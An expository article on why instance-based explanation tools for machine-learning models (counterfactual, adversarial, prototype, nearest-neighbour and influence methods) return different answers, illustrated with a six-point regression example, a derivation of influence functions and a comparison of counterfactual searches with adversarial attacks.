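# Disagreement between instance-based explanation tools, and how to compare them fairly

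## What instance-based explanation tools return

An instance-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's prediction by pointing to a data point, or instance, such as a loan applicant, an image or a document. The instance whose prediction needs explaining is the query. The tools that produce these explanations are programs from explainable AI, the field that tries to make opaque models intelligible. Other tools in that field return rules, written reasons or importance scores for input features. Instances appeal partly because people already reason from cases, as *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), points out. However, two tools working on the same model and the same query often return different instances.

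A rejected loan application shows how easily five kinds of tool can return five different records, even when all of them work correctly. In lecture slides by SLDS LMU, a statistics and data science group in Munich, a 52-year-old man with an unskilled job applies for $10,000 over 24 months to buy a television, and the model rejects him. A counterfactual tool shows him an altered version of his record, with a skilled job and a loan of $8,000, which the model accepts. An adversarial tool might give the model's developer a record almost identical to his, with the amount a few dollars lower, that the model wrongly approves. A prototype tool would show a past applicant typical of those the bank rejects. A nearest-neighbour tool would show the past applicant whose record most resembles his. An influence tool would show an old loan in the training data that lowered his score, perhaps a default by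 someone quite unlike him.

People also want different things from an explanation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy et al., 2019) describes a bank that uses IBM's explanation toolkit. A loan officer who wants to check an approval uses ProtoDash, a tool that selects prototypes, to look at similar applicants whom the bank also approved. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change gets an explanation from a contrastive tool. An executive cares little about individual cases and asks for a simplified model of the whole system.

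### The families and their questions

*Explanations Based on Item Response Theory (eXirt)* (Ribeiro Filho, Cardoso and colleagues, 2022) follows a textbook by Christoph Molnar in naming four main types of explanation by example: counterfactuals, adversarial examples, prototypes and influential instances. The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue page *Instance-Based Methods*, however, has no adversarial category, and Poché and colleagues add similar examples, which nearest-neighbour tools return.

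A counterfactual is an instance close to the query that the model classifies differently. Poché and colleagues give a definition that, lightly rewritten, reads

$$\mathrm{CF}(q)=\underset{x\in S,\; h(x)\neq h(q)}{\arg\min}\ \mathrm{dist}(q,x)$$

where $q$ is the query, $h$ the model and $S$ the set of instances that the tool may choose from. Both $S$ and the distance are up to the tool's designer, and a good deal of later disagreement starts there. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, who brought the idea into explainable AI, turn it into a search:

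$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(q,x')$$

The first term penalises a candidate $x'$ whose output $f(x')$ misses the desired output $y'$, and the second penalises distance from the query. The search starts with a modest weight $\lambda$, solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. Unlike ordinary model training, the search adjusts the input and keeps the parameters fixed.

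Counterfactual tools vary in how much access to the model they need. According to a companion lecture by SLDS LMU, some follow gradients (the slopes of the model's output with respect to its inputs), some solve an integer program, and some, such as genetic algorithms, need only the prediction function, which lets them submit an input and read the output. A few also need data. The tool in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019) answers a counterfactual question but borrows from prototype methods, steering its search towards a prototype of the target class.

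Adversarial examples come from small, deliberately worst-case changes to an input that make the model give an incorrect answer. Calling the answer incorrect presupposes a right one, which the counterfactual definition does not require. Poché and colleagues separate the two families by purpose, since counterfactuals explain a decision and adversarial examples mostly test robustness. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) instead separates them by which parts of the input change, with adversarial tools altering the less important parts and counterfactual tools the significant ones. The two criteria may classify the same example differently.

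Prototypes are instances that represent a class or a whole dataset. Many prototype tools also return criticisms, the instances that the prototypes represent badly. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) instead defines prototypes as instances that the model predicts well and criticisms as those it predicts badly. This definition depends on the model's accuracy rather than the shape of the data, so a typical patient whom the model predicts badly could be a prototype under the first definition but a criticism under the second.

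Nearest-neighbour tools return the $k$ training instances closest to the query. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, stress that this requires choosing a distance function and a space in which to measure it. Distance between raw inputs compares loan applicants by age, income and so on. Distance between the activations of a network's last hidden layer compares them as the network represents them, so two applicants with very different raw inputs may be close together. Other variants include weighting each feature by its importance to the model. Many of these tools don't check whether the model gives the neighbour the same prediction as the query, so a rejected applicant may find that his "similar case" got the loan.

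Influence is how much a training instance changed the model's behaviour on the query. The most direct way to measure it is leave-one-out retraining, which removes one instance, trains the model again, and records the change in the prediction or in the loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. Doing this for every instance takes one training run per instance, so most tools estimate influence instead. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang popularised in machine learning in 2017, use the slope and curvature of the loss at the finished model. Tracing tools replay training from checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at various stages, so they work only if those copies were saved.

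| Kind of tool | Question | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | What is the closest instance on which the model decides otherwise? | Prediction function; sometimes gradients or training data | One instance or a small set |
| Adversarial | What slight change makes the model err? | Prediction function or gradients, and the correct label | Usually one altered input |
| Prototype | Which instances represent this class or dataset? | Dataset; the model is often optional | A set, sometimes with weights |
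| Nearest neighbour | Which training instances most resemble the query? | Training data, a distance and a space to measure it in | A short ordered list |
| Influence | Which training instances changed the model's behaviour on the query, and by how much? | Training data, plus gradients, checkpoints or the means to retrain | A score for every training instance |

The outputs in the last column are hard to compare directly. A full ranking of 50,000 training instances can't be compared with a single altered loan application until the ranking is shortened, and there is more than one way to shorten it. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, note that a user can ask for the most influential instances, which have the largest scores regardless of sign, or the most helpful ones, which have the most positive scores. These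 two lists can differ even though they come from the same scores. *AIDE* (2024) builds a small explanation from training instances that support the prediction and others that oppose it, chosen based on their labels, closeness to the query and diversity. Sign conventions can also differ between tools. Removing a helpful instance and giving it extra weight change the loss in opposite directions, so a tool that measures one and a tool that measures the other can agree completely yet produce reversed rankings.

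### Native and generated instances

A tool can select native instances from the dataset or construct generated ones. The counterfactual definition above differs between the two only in $S$, which is the training set for native instances and the set of all possible inputs for generated ones. Nearest-neighbour and influence tools return native instances, and adversarial tools return generated ones. Prototypes are usually native, and counterfactuals can be either.

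Native instances have the advantage of being real, but they may be far from the case being explained. A sparse dataset may hold no accepted applicant who closely resembles the rejected man, and the nearest one may differ from him in eight features. A generated counterfactual can stay close by changing only two features, but it may describe a person who could not exist. Wachter and colleagues argue that coming from a "possible world" matters at least as much as being close. A tool that returns only native instances and a tool that generates its own will almost never return the same point, so the number of exact matches between them will be near zero whatever the model is like.

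Definitions of a native counterfactual also differ slightly. Poché and colleagues define it as a training instance on which the model's *prediction* differs from its prediction on the query. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the nearest training instance whose *label* differs from the model's prediction on the query. If the model rejects a loan applicant, and the closest candidate is someone who got a loan but whom the model would also have rejected, the label rule selects that person and the prediction rule selects someone else.

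### One prediction or the whole dataset, with or without the model

Some outputs explain one prediction, and others summarise a dataset or a model. Counterfactuals and neighbours are specific to one query. A set of prototypes for the class "rejected" is the same for every rejected applicant, so explaining one case takes a further step, such as showing the applicant the nearest prototype. Influence tools can rank training instances by their effect on one prediction or on the model as a whole.

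Users can easily misjudge whether the model plays any part in selecting the instances. Poché and colleagues observe that most prototype tools select their instances without relying on the model. Arya and colleagues, for instance, direct the loan officer to ProtoDash for a local explanation of the model's decision, yet their software classes ProtoDash among the "data explainers", which use unsupervised techniques to explain datasets. Presumably the model affects the result only through the data the user provides, such as when the user limits the search to applicants whom the model approved.

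The same holds for some tools for tracing a language model's output to its training data. Schoenegger and Roth sort these by source of information: loss gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) from a separate model, and word overlap. The last two don't use the internals of the model under study. If swapping in a different model, with the same data and query, could not change a tool's output, then that output describes the data. It may still be useful, but when it differs from the output of an influence tool, the difference is poor evidence that the model is hard to explain.

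### Two senses of "base algorithm"

In this literature, "base algorithm" can refer to either the explanation tool or the procedure used to train the model, sometimes within a single paper. In *Black Box Model Explanations and the Expectation of Human Interpretation*, Ribeiro Filho, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) compare six tools on a model that predicts homicides in the Brazilian city of Belém. Their overview of the tools has a column headed "Base algorithm", with entries such as game theory and information theory. Elsewhere, they describe a model as a dataset "together with the base algorithm", meaning random forest or gradient boosting, two procedures for training models out of many decision trees. Those six tools rank features, not instances, but the same ambiguity affects writing about instance-based tools. Arya and colleagues, for example, use "base algorithms" to refer to the tool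 ProtoDash.

The claim that disagreement depends on the base algorithm could refer to the tool's algorithm or the learning algorithm. The *tool's algorithm* is the objective, distance and search a tool uses to pick instances, while the *learning algorithm* is the method used to train the model. A researcher can test the effect of the tool's algorithm by changing the tools while keeping the model fixed, and the effect of the learning algorithm by training the model in a different way while keeping the tools fixed.

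### Three situations that look like disagreement

In the eXirt paper, Ribeiro Filho and colleagues compare feature rankings from seven tools but choose not to compare the tools' results for single instances. They expect those results to differ, and think that so many comparisons would make the conclusions imprecise. This worry is reasonable if every difference is treated the same way, but differences arise in at least three ways.

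The tools may answer different questions. This is obvious for tools from different families but easy to miss within a family, where Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that researchers commonly mistake it for inaccuracy. They define the specification of an influence tool as three choices: which behaviour to measure, which change to make to the data, and which training process follows the change. One tool might find the past loan that would most raise the rejected man's score if the bank deleted it and retrained the model from scratch. Another might find the past loan that would most lower his score if the model took one more training step on it. Both are called influence, and the two rankings can differ even when both are exactly right. For counterfactual tools, the choice of distance plays a similar role because it determines what "closest" means.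 Wachter and colleagues use Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute changes, to get answers that alter only a few features, whereas Euclidean distance generally favours small changes spread over all of them.

Alternatively, the tools may share a specification and differ in estimation error, the gap between a tool's score and the exact value under that specification. Li and colleagues caution that when two tools share a specification but produce different rankings, at least one is in error, but the disagreement doesn't reveal which. Finding out requires a reference ranking for the same specification, which often takes a great deal of computation. Counterfactual tools are easier to compare. If two candidates both reverse the decision and the tools use the same distance, anyone can measure which candidate is closer, though an even closer one may exist.

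Finally, one question may have several equally good answers. A smaller loan and a shorter repayment period might each get the man approved, at the same distance from his actual application. SLDS LMU call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, and note that some tools return one counterfactual, some return a diverse set, and others leave the choice to the user. Influence scores can also tie. If two training records are identical and the order of training makes no difference, their exact leave-one-out scores are equal, and which one is listed first is arbitrary. The number of answers also depends on the type of explanation. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual, only some of which are guaranteed to exist for every query. In its running example, one type yields a single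 explanation for a query and another yields eight.

These situations can overlap. Wachter and colleagues start their search from several random points because it can get stuck in a local minimum, a candidate that is better than those near it but not necessarily the best overall. They keep the best result as the counterfactual and suggest offering the various minima as a diverse set. The other results are errors if the question was "what is the closest accepted application?", but good answers if it was "what are some ways to get accepted?"

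## A worked example with six data points

Five kinds of tool can return five different correct answers from just six training points on a line. Points A, B and C, at −3, −2 and −1, have the label −1. Points D, E and F, at 1, 2 and 6, have the label +1. In a lending example, the position $x$ could be a credit score centred on zero, with −1 for a default and +1 for a repaid loan. F would then be a borrower with an unusually high score.

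The model has one parameter, the slope $w$, and its output is $f(x)=wx$. It predicts +1 when the output is positive and −1 when it is negative. The learning algorithm is least squares, which picks the slope with the smallest total squared loss, $\sum_i (y_i-wx_i)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}=\frac{3+2+1+1+2+6}{9+4+1+1+4+36}=\frac{15}{55}\approx 0.273$$

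The query is at $x=1.4$ and its true label is +1. The model's output there is 0.382, so it predicts the right class, with a squared loss of $(1-0.382)^2=0.382$. The output and the loss round to the same number by coincidence. The table lists the values each tool uses for each point. The last three columns come from refitting the slope without that point.

| Point | $x$ | Label | Distance to query | Total distance to its class | $w$ after removal | Query loss after removal | Change in query loss |
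|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −1 | 4.4 | 3 | 0.261 | 0.403 | +0.021 |
| B | −2 | −1 | 3.4 | 2 | 0.255 | 0.414 | +0.031 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 2.4 | 3 | 0.259 | 0.406 | +0.024 |
| D | 1 | +1 | 0.4 | 6 | 0.259 | 0.406 | +0.024 |
| E | 2 | +1 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.255 | 0.414 | +0.031 |
| F | 6 | +1 | 4.6 | 9 | 0.474 | 0.113 | −0.269 |

### The five answers

The nearest neighbour is D, at a distance of 0.4. A tool that measures similarity by the inner product, which here is 1.4 times $x$, would instead return F, with a score of 8.4 against 1.4 for D. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, point out that the two rules are equivalent if all points have the same norm, or length. Here, F is six times as long as D. Li and colleagues show that the inner product also exactly measures an unusual kind of influence, which is how much the query's output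 would rise if the model took one small step in the direction of a training point's features, ignoring that point's label.

A simple prototype tool returns the medoid of each class, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. Here it returns E, whose total is 1 + 4 = 5, against 6 for D and 9 for F. Picking the point closest to the class average of 3 also gives E.

The nearest native counterfactual is C, the closest training point that the model puts in the other class. Small differences between tools of this type don't matter here. According to Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), the What-If Tool searches the whole training set, while the basic version of their own tool, NICE, considers only training points that the model classifies correctly. This model classifies all six correctly, so both tools return C. Other versions of NICE build a counterfactual by copying some of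 the neighbour's feature values into the query, but this example has only one feature, so they can only copy C's position.

A generated counterfactual can be closer than C. The model's prediction changes at 0, so a point just below 0 is enough, at a distance of about 1.4 instead of 2.4. No such point is the closest, because there is always another between it and 0, so a real tool stops at some tolerance such as −0.01. Whether this point is also an adversarial example depends on its true label. The point is sufficient only if the user just wants to cross the boundary. The search by Wachter and colleagues takes a desired output $y'$, and a user might naturally enter −1, the label of the other class. The search would then move toward $x'=-1/0.273=-3.67$, which is further away than A.

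F has the largest absolute influence of any training point. The model outputs $6\times0.273=1.64$ at F, where the label is 1. Squared loss penalises overshooting as much as falling short, so F pulls the slope down. Removing F raises the slope to 9/19 = 0.474 and the query's output to 0.663, which reduces the query's loss from 0.382 to 0.113. Every other removal changes the loss by less than an eighth as much. F is also the training point furthest from the query. Yadav and Chaudhuri, citing earlier work, mention that influence functions tend to return outliers, and F is an outlier in the sense that its $x$ is far from the rest.

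But F influences the model's output, not its decision. Removing any one point leaves the slope positive and the boundary at 0, so no prediction changes class anywhere on the line. An influence tool that measured changes in the predicted class would give all six points a score of zero, which would also be correct.

### How sign conventions change the answer

The most helpful training points, meaning those whose removal raises the query's loss most, are B and E. These two points are mirror images, so each adds 2 to the numerator of the fraction for $w$ and 4 to the denominator, and they tie exactly. F ranks last here, although it ranks first when the tool ignores signs.

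Taking the top of a ranking is risky without checking how the tool defines its scores, because definitions can have opposite signs. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, define the effect of a removal as the value after removal minus the value before. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, subtract in the opposite order. Both papers then look for the maximum. For the slope, the maximum is F, at +0.201, under Hu and colleagues' definition, and B and E, at +0.018, under Konrad and Kuschnig's. For the query's loss, the points swap. Konrad and Kuschnig note that users can adjust the target function to get the other sign, but users have to know that this is necessary.

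Koh and Liang's basic score, by contrast, is the rate at which the query's loss changes as a training point gains weight. For F this is +0.721, because more weight on F raises the query's loss. They estimate the effect of removal by multiplying the score by $-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training points, which gives −0.120 for F. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, print the same formula but describe the score divided by $n$, with no minus sign, as the change in loss on removal. Taken literally, that predicts that removing F raises the loss by 0.120, but the loss actually falls. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means removal would lower the model's confidence in its prediction, so F's score would be negative.

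Tracing tools can give F the opposite sign for a reason unrelated to convention. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which estimates how much each training point reduced the query's loss during training. Points with positive scores are called proponents and points with negative scores opponents, corresponding to Koh and Liang's "helpful" and "harmful" points. The practical version takes the dot product of the loss gradients at the training point and the query, multiplies it by the step size, and sums the results over saved checkpoints.

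Suppose training starts from a slope of zero and we save a checkpoint at $w=0.1$. The output at F is only 0.6, so a training step on F raises the slope, which lowers the loss on the query. With the step size set to 1, F's score is 11.6, the highest of the six. At the final slope of 0.273, the output at F is too high, and F's score is −13.2, the only negative one. F is therefore the strongest proponent at one checkpoint and the only opponent at the other, so its total depends on which checkpoints we save. TracIn measures what F contributed during training, whereas leave-one-out retraining measures how the model would differ without F.

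Garima and colleagues consider leave-one-out the worse measure when the data contain copies, because removing one copy may do little even if the copies together matter a great deal. This happens with the six points when a second copy of F is added. Removing one copy then lowers the query's loss by 0.076, compared with 0.269 when F is unique, and removing both lowers it by 0.345.

### Deriving the influence function

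Koh and Liang's derivation starts by giving one training point $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. Let $R(w)$ be the average loss over the $n$ training points, $\hat w$ the slope that minimises it, and $\ell_z(w)$ the loss at $z$. The slope with the extra weight is

$$\hat w_\epsilon=\underset{w}{\arg\min}\ \big[R(w)+\epsilon\,\ell_z(w)\big]$$

Each point already has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. At the new minimum the derivative is zero:

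$$R'(\hat w_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\ell_z'(\hat w_\epsilon)=0$$

Now write $\Delta=\hat w_\epsilon-\hat w$ for the change in slope, and approximate both derivatives by straight lines around $\hat w$:

$$R'(\hat w)+\epsilon\,\ell_z'(\hat w)+\big[R''(\hat w)+\epsilon\,\ell_z''(\hat w)\big]\Delta\approx0$$

The first term is zero because $\hat w$ minimises $R$. The influence function also drops $\epsilon\,\ell_z''(\hat w)\,\Delta$. This is reasonable for a very small $\epsilon$, since $\Delta$ is then small as well and their product is negligible. What remains is

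$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon\,\frac{\ell_z'(\hat w)}{R''(\hat w)}$$

In a model with many parameters, the gradient replaces $\ell_z'$, and multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) replaces dividing by $R''$. Multiplying the resulting change in parameters by the gradient of the query's loss gives an estimated change in that loss.

For F, the derivative of the loss is $-2\times6\times(1-1.636)=7.64$. The second derivatives of all six losses add up to $2\times55=110$, so $R''=110/6$. With $\epsilon=-1/6$, the predicted change in slope is $7.64/110=0.069$. Retraining without F changes the slope by 0.201, almost three times as much.

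The whole error comes from the dropped term. A weight change of one sixth is not very small, and F alone accounts for 72 of the 110 units of curvature. If we keep the term, we divide by $110-72=38$ instead of 110 and get $7.64/38=0.201$, the exact answer. Dividing the original estimate by $1-36/55$ gives the same result.

The fraction 36/55, or 0.655, is F's leverage. In linear regression generally, the leverage of point $i$ is $h_i=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$, where $X$ is the matrix of all training inputs, and in this one-parameter model it is simply $x_i^2/55$. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves that leverage always lies between 0 and 1 and averages the number of parameters divided by the number of points, which here is 1/6. It also equals the rate at which the model's output at a point responds to that point's own label. If F's label rose by 0.1, the output at F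 would rise by 0.065. The textbook's exact formula for leaving out one point, written for this model, is

$$\hat w_{-i}-\hat w=-\frac{x_i\,(y_i-\hat w x_i)}{\left(\sum_j x_j^2\right)(1-h_i)}$$

Without the factor $1-h_i$, this is the influence function's estimate.

| Point | Leverage | Estimated change in $w$ | Exact change in $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.164 | −0.0099 | −0.0119 |
| B, E | 0.073 | −0.0165 | −0.0178 |
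| C, D | 0.018 | −0.0132 | −0.0135 |
| F | 0.655 | +0.0694 | +0.2010 |

The estimates are good for the four points near the middle and poor for F, yet they put the six points in the right order. Basu and colleagues often prefer to judge influence estimates by rank correlation, which would give the influence function a perfect score here. But Hu and colleagues prove that in linear regression the influence function can rank the wrong point first. They show a small dataset in which removing another point, with higher leverage, changes the prediction more than removing the top-ranked one.

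Correcting for leverage gives the exact slope, but the estimated change in loss can still be wrong. The query's loss initially falls by 1.73 per unit of slope, so multiplying by the exact slope change of 0.201 predicts a fall of 0.348. The real fall is 0.269, because the loss curve flattens as the output approaches 1. The uncorrected estimate of 0.120 was too low. Recomputing the loss at the exact new slope gives the correct fall.

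Keeping the dropped term is the same as taking one step of Newton's method. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) note in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that this step is exact when the loss is quadratic. For other losses it is an approximation, but often a better one than the influence function. The paper analyses logistic regression, a standard classification model, on random Gaussian inputs with $d$ features, where $d$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. When one random point is removed, the Newton step's typical error scales as $d/n^2$ and its difference from the influence function scales as $d^{3/2}/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The influence function's disadvantage therefore grows with the number of features.

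The leverage correction also helps on real data. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) tested it with logistic regression on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training points. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects of removal, while the corrected scores closely matched the results of retraining. The ordinary and corrected scores nearly agreed when training points far outnumbered parameters or when regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, was strong. Deep networks have further sources of error.

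### Changing the learning algorithm

We can keep the same data and query but replace least squares with a simpler learning algorithm, which puts a threshold midway between the highest point labelled −1 and the lowest point labelled +1. Those points are C and D, so the threshold is at 0, and the new model makes the same predictions as the old one everywhere except possibly at 0.

F's influence falls to exactly zero, because the threshold would stay where it is whether F were at 6, at 600 or missing. A, B and E also have no influence. Removing C moves the threshold to −0.5, halfway between B and D, and removing D moves it to 0.5, halfway between C and E. The query's distance from the threshold changes from 1.4 to 1.9 or 0.9, respectively. Neither removal changes its predicted class, so C and D are influential only if the tool measures distance from the threshold. For a query at 0.3, removing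 D would change the predicted class.

The influence-function formula doesn't apply directly to this algorithm, which has no smooth loss to differentiate. Koh and Liang had a related problem with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes. Its loss has a sharp corner, and the second derivative doesn't show how close a training point is to that corner, so influence functions greatly overestimated the effects of removing points. When they calculated influence on a smoothed version of the loss, the correlation with the results of retraining reached 0.95.

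The other four answers do not change. D is still the nearest neighbour and E the prototype, since neither depends on the model. C is still the native counterfactual, and the generated one is still just below 0. Both counterfactuals depend on the model only through the position of the boundary, which both learning algorithms happen to put at 0. Adding an intercept to the least-squares model, so that $f(x)=a+wx$, moves the boundary to 0.5. The generated counterfactual then moves to just below 0.5, while the native one remains C.

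Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar counterfactuals either. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) compares classifiers built on different pretrained encoders, the networks that turn raw inputs into numerical features. Pairs with almost the same validation loss could differ widely in how often the counterfactual search succeeded and how far from the query it had to go.

### How much one example can prove

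Tools can disagree even when the model is very simple and none of the tools is wrong. In the six-point example, each tool's answer follows exactly from its own definition, and retraining the model leaves no estimation error.

These six points can't show how often tools disagree in practice, because their positions were chosen to produce disagreement. Moving the query from 1.4 to 1.6 makes E the nearest neighbour as well as the prototype. Moving it to 5 makes F both the nearest neighbour and the most influential point. F is also the most helpful point in that case, since removing it raises the query's loss from 0.13 to 1.87. If F moves to 3 and the query stays at 1.4, F ties with A for the largest influence. Measuring how often tools disagree would require many queries on real data and models.

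The example may understate how much tools disagree, because it has only one feature. With a single feature, Manhattan and Euclidean distance are identical, so two counterfactual tools that differ only in which distance they use would agree here but could disagree on a real loan application.

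## When counterfactual and adversarial tools give the same answer

In the six-point example, the generated counterfactual was a point just below 0, and its true label determined whether it was also an adversarial example. The same ambiguity arises with real models. Counterfactual and adversarial tools both search for a small change to the query that alters the model's output, and with the right settings they solve the same problem.

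### The two optimisation problems

For a fixed weight $\lambda$, the counterfactual search of Wachter and colleagues minimises the expression on the left, and a standard minimal-perturbation attack minimises the one on the right.

$$\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(q,x')\qquad\qquad c\,\ell(x')+d(q,x')$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss that falls to zero once the model changes its answer, and $c$ is its weight. Some attacks drop the loss and minimise $d(q,x')$ subject to the constraint $h(x')\neq h(q)$. The counterfactual search also approximates a constrained problem, since it keeps raising $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$.

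The best solutions are the same if both tools use the same distance, both can change the same features within the same ranges, and the counterfactual target $y'$ is the score at which the decision flips. If an attack finds a point past the decision boundary, the straight line from the query to that point crosses the boundary closer to the query, so the best attack lies at the boundary, as does the best counterfactual. This argument works for any continuous score, including a neural network's, although neither tool is certain to find the best point. With more than two classes, both tools must also target the same class.

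Wachter and colleagues describe the target of DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, as "a counterfactual by a different name". They also criticise the standard attacks for using distances that favour small changes to many variables. Their own Manhattan distance divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies.

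The choice of distance can change the answer a lot. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades, then asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score of 48. Under plain squared Euclidean distance, with race held fixed, the answer was a grade-point average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade-point averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an impossible change to them added little to the distance. Under the weighted Manhattan distance, the grade-point average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

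### Equivalence in a linear model

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, work out what happens when the score is linear, $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, and the distance is squared Euclidean. They put the weight $\lambda$ on the distance instead of on the prediction error, so a small $\lambda$ in their formulas corresponds to a large one in Wachter and colleagues'. With target score $s$, the counterfactual search and DeepFool change the query by

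$$\delta_{\mathrm{CF}}=\frac{s-f(q)}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w\qquad\qquad \delta_{\mathrm{DF}}=\frac{-f(q)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Both changes point along $w$, the direction in which the score rises fastest. They become equal when $s=0$ and $\lambda$ shrinks to zero.

A linear model scores applicants by $f(x)=3x_1+4x_2-12$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ might be rescaled income and savings. A rejected applicant at $(1,1)$ has a score of −5, and the weight vector $w=(3,4)$ has $\lVert w\rVert^2=25$.

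| Tool and setting | Change to the query | Euclidean length | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | (0.600, 0.800) | 1.000 | 0 |
| Counterfactual, $s=0$, $\lambda=1$ | (0.577, 0.769) | 0.962 | −0.192 |
| Counterfactual, $s=0$, $\lambda=0.01$ | (0.600, 0.800) | 1.000 | −0.002 |
| Counterfactual, $s=1$, $\lambda\to0$ | (0.720, 0.960) | 1.200 | 1 |
| Either family, Manhattan distance | (0, 1.250) | 1.250 | 0 |

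With $\lambda=1$ the counterfactual search stops short of the boundary, so the applicant would still be rejected. With $s=1$ it overshoots. The last row uses a different distance, and an attack would give the same result as a counterfactual tool under that distance. Someone who ran DeepFool and a Manhattan counterfactual tool on this model might attribute the difference in results to the two families of tools, but it comes entirely from the norm.

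Pawelczyk and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the penalty form above. They find that the attack moves the query by $c\,w$, so it matches the counterfactual search when $c=(s-f(q))/\lVert w\rVert^2$ and $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. In the example, where $s=0$, $c=0.2$. This condition is stricter than necessary, since any $c$ above 0.2 gives the same answer because the attack's loss is already zero at the boundary and going further only adds distance.

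They also bound how far apart the answers can be when the settings don't match. For DeepFool the bound is

$$\lVert x_{\mathrm{CF}}-x_{\mathrm{DF}}\rVert\le\left\lVert\frac{s-f(q)}{\lambda}\left(I-\frac{ww^\top}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert^2}\right)+\frac{f(q)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}I\right\rVert\lVert w\rVert$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The ingredients are the gap between the query's score and the target, the size of the gradient $w$, and $\lambda$. The Carlini–Wagner bound has $-cI$ as its last term instead.

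The bound is correct but can be extremely loose. In the example with $s=0$ and $\lambda=1$, it comes to 24, while the two answers are actually 0.038 apart. With $\lambda=0.01$ the answers are only 0.0004 apart, yet the bound rises to about 2,500. The matrix norm allows for a difference in any direction, whereas both tools move along $w$. For a linear model it is better to subtract the two formulas directly, which for $s=0$ gives a distance of

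$$\frac{\lambda\,|f(q)|}{\lVert w\rVert\,(\lambda+\lVert w\rVert^2)}$$

So the answers are closer for queries near the boundary, as Pawelczyk and colleagues also conclude from their bound.

Their other result concerns two tools that search through a generative model. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual tool, encodes the query as a short list of numbers, changes that code slightly, and decodes it into a new record. The natural adversarial example attack (NAE) works in much the same way. If the two share an encoder and decoder and every feature may change, their objectives are identical. Their outputs can still differ because both tools sample candidates at random. Pawelczyk and colleagues bound the difference by $L(r_C+r_{\mathrm{NAE}})$, where $r_C$ and $r_{\mathrm{NAE}}$ are the search radii at which the tools succeed and $L$ limits how much the decoder can stretch distances. This bound follows from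 both answers being near the query, so it would hold even if the tools moved in opposite directions.

### How closely the tools agree on real data

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested these results on three tabular datasets: Adult (48,842 people, predicting income), COMPAS (10,000 defendants, predicting bail decisions) and German Credit (1,000 loan applications). They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each, then ran the tools on test cases with an unfavourable prediction. No measured distance exceeded its bound. The theorems already guarantee this for logistic regression, whose score is linear, if the tools reach their exact solutions. The neural networks were a harder test because their bounds rely on a local linear approximation.

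They also measured whether the tools changed the same features, using the rank correlation between the two changes. The table gives averages over the test cases. "Wachter" refers to the counterfactual search of Wachter and colleagues.

| Data and model | Wachter and DeepFool | Wachter and Carlini–Wagner | C-CHVAE and NAE | Wachter and NAE | C-CHVAE and DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
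| COMPAS, network | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Adult, logistic | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Adult, network | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| German Credit, logistic | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| German Credit, network | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Every column pairs a counterfactual tool with an adversarial one. In the first three columns, both tools search the same way, either by following gradients or by using a generative model, and the correlations range from 0.88 to 1.00. In the last two, the tools search differently, and no correlation is above 0.83. A tool's search method therefore predicts its answer better than whether its makers call it an explanation or an attack.

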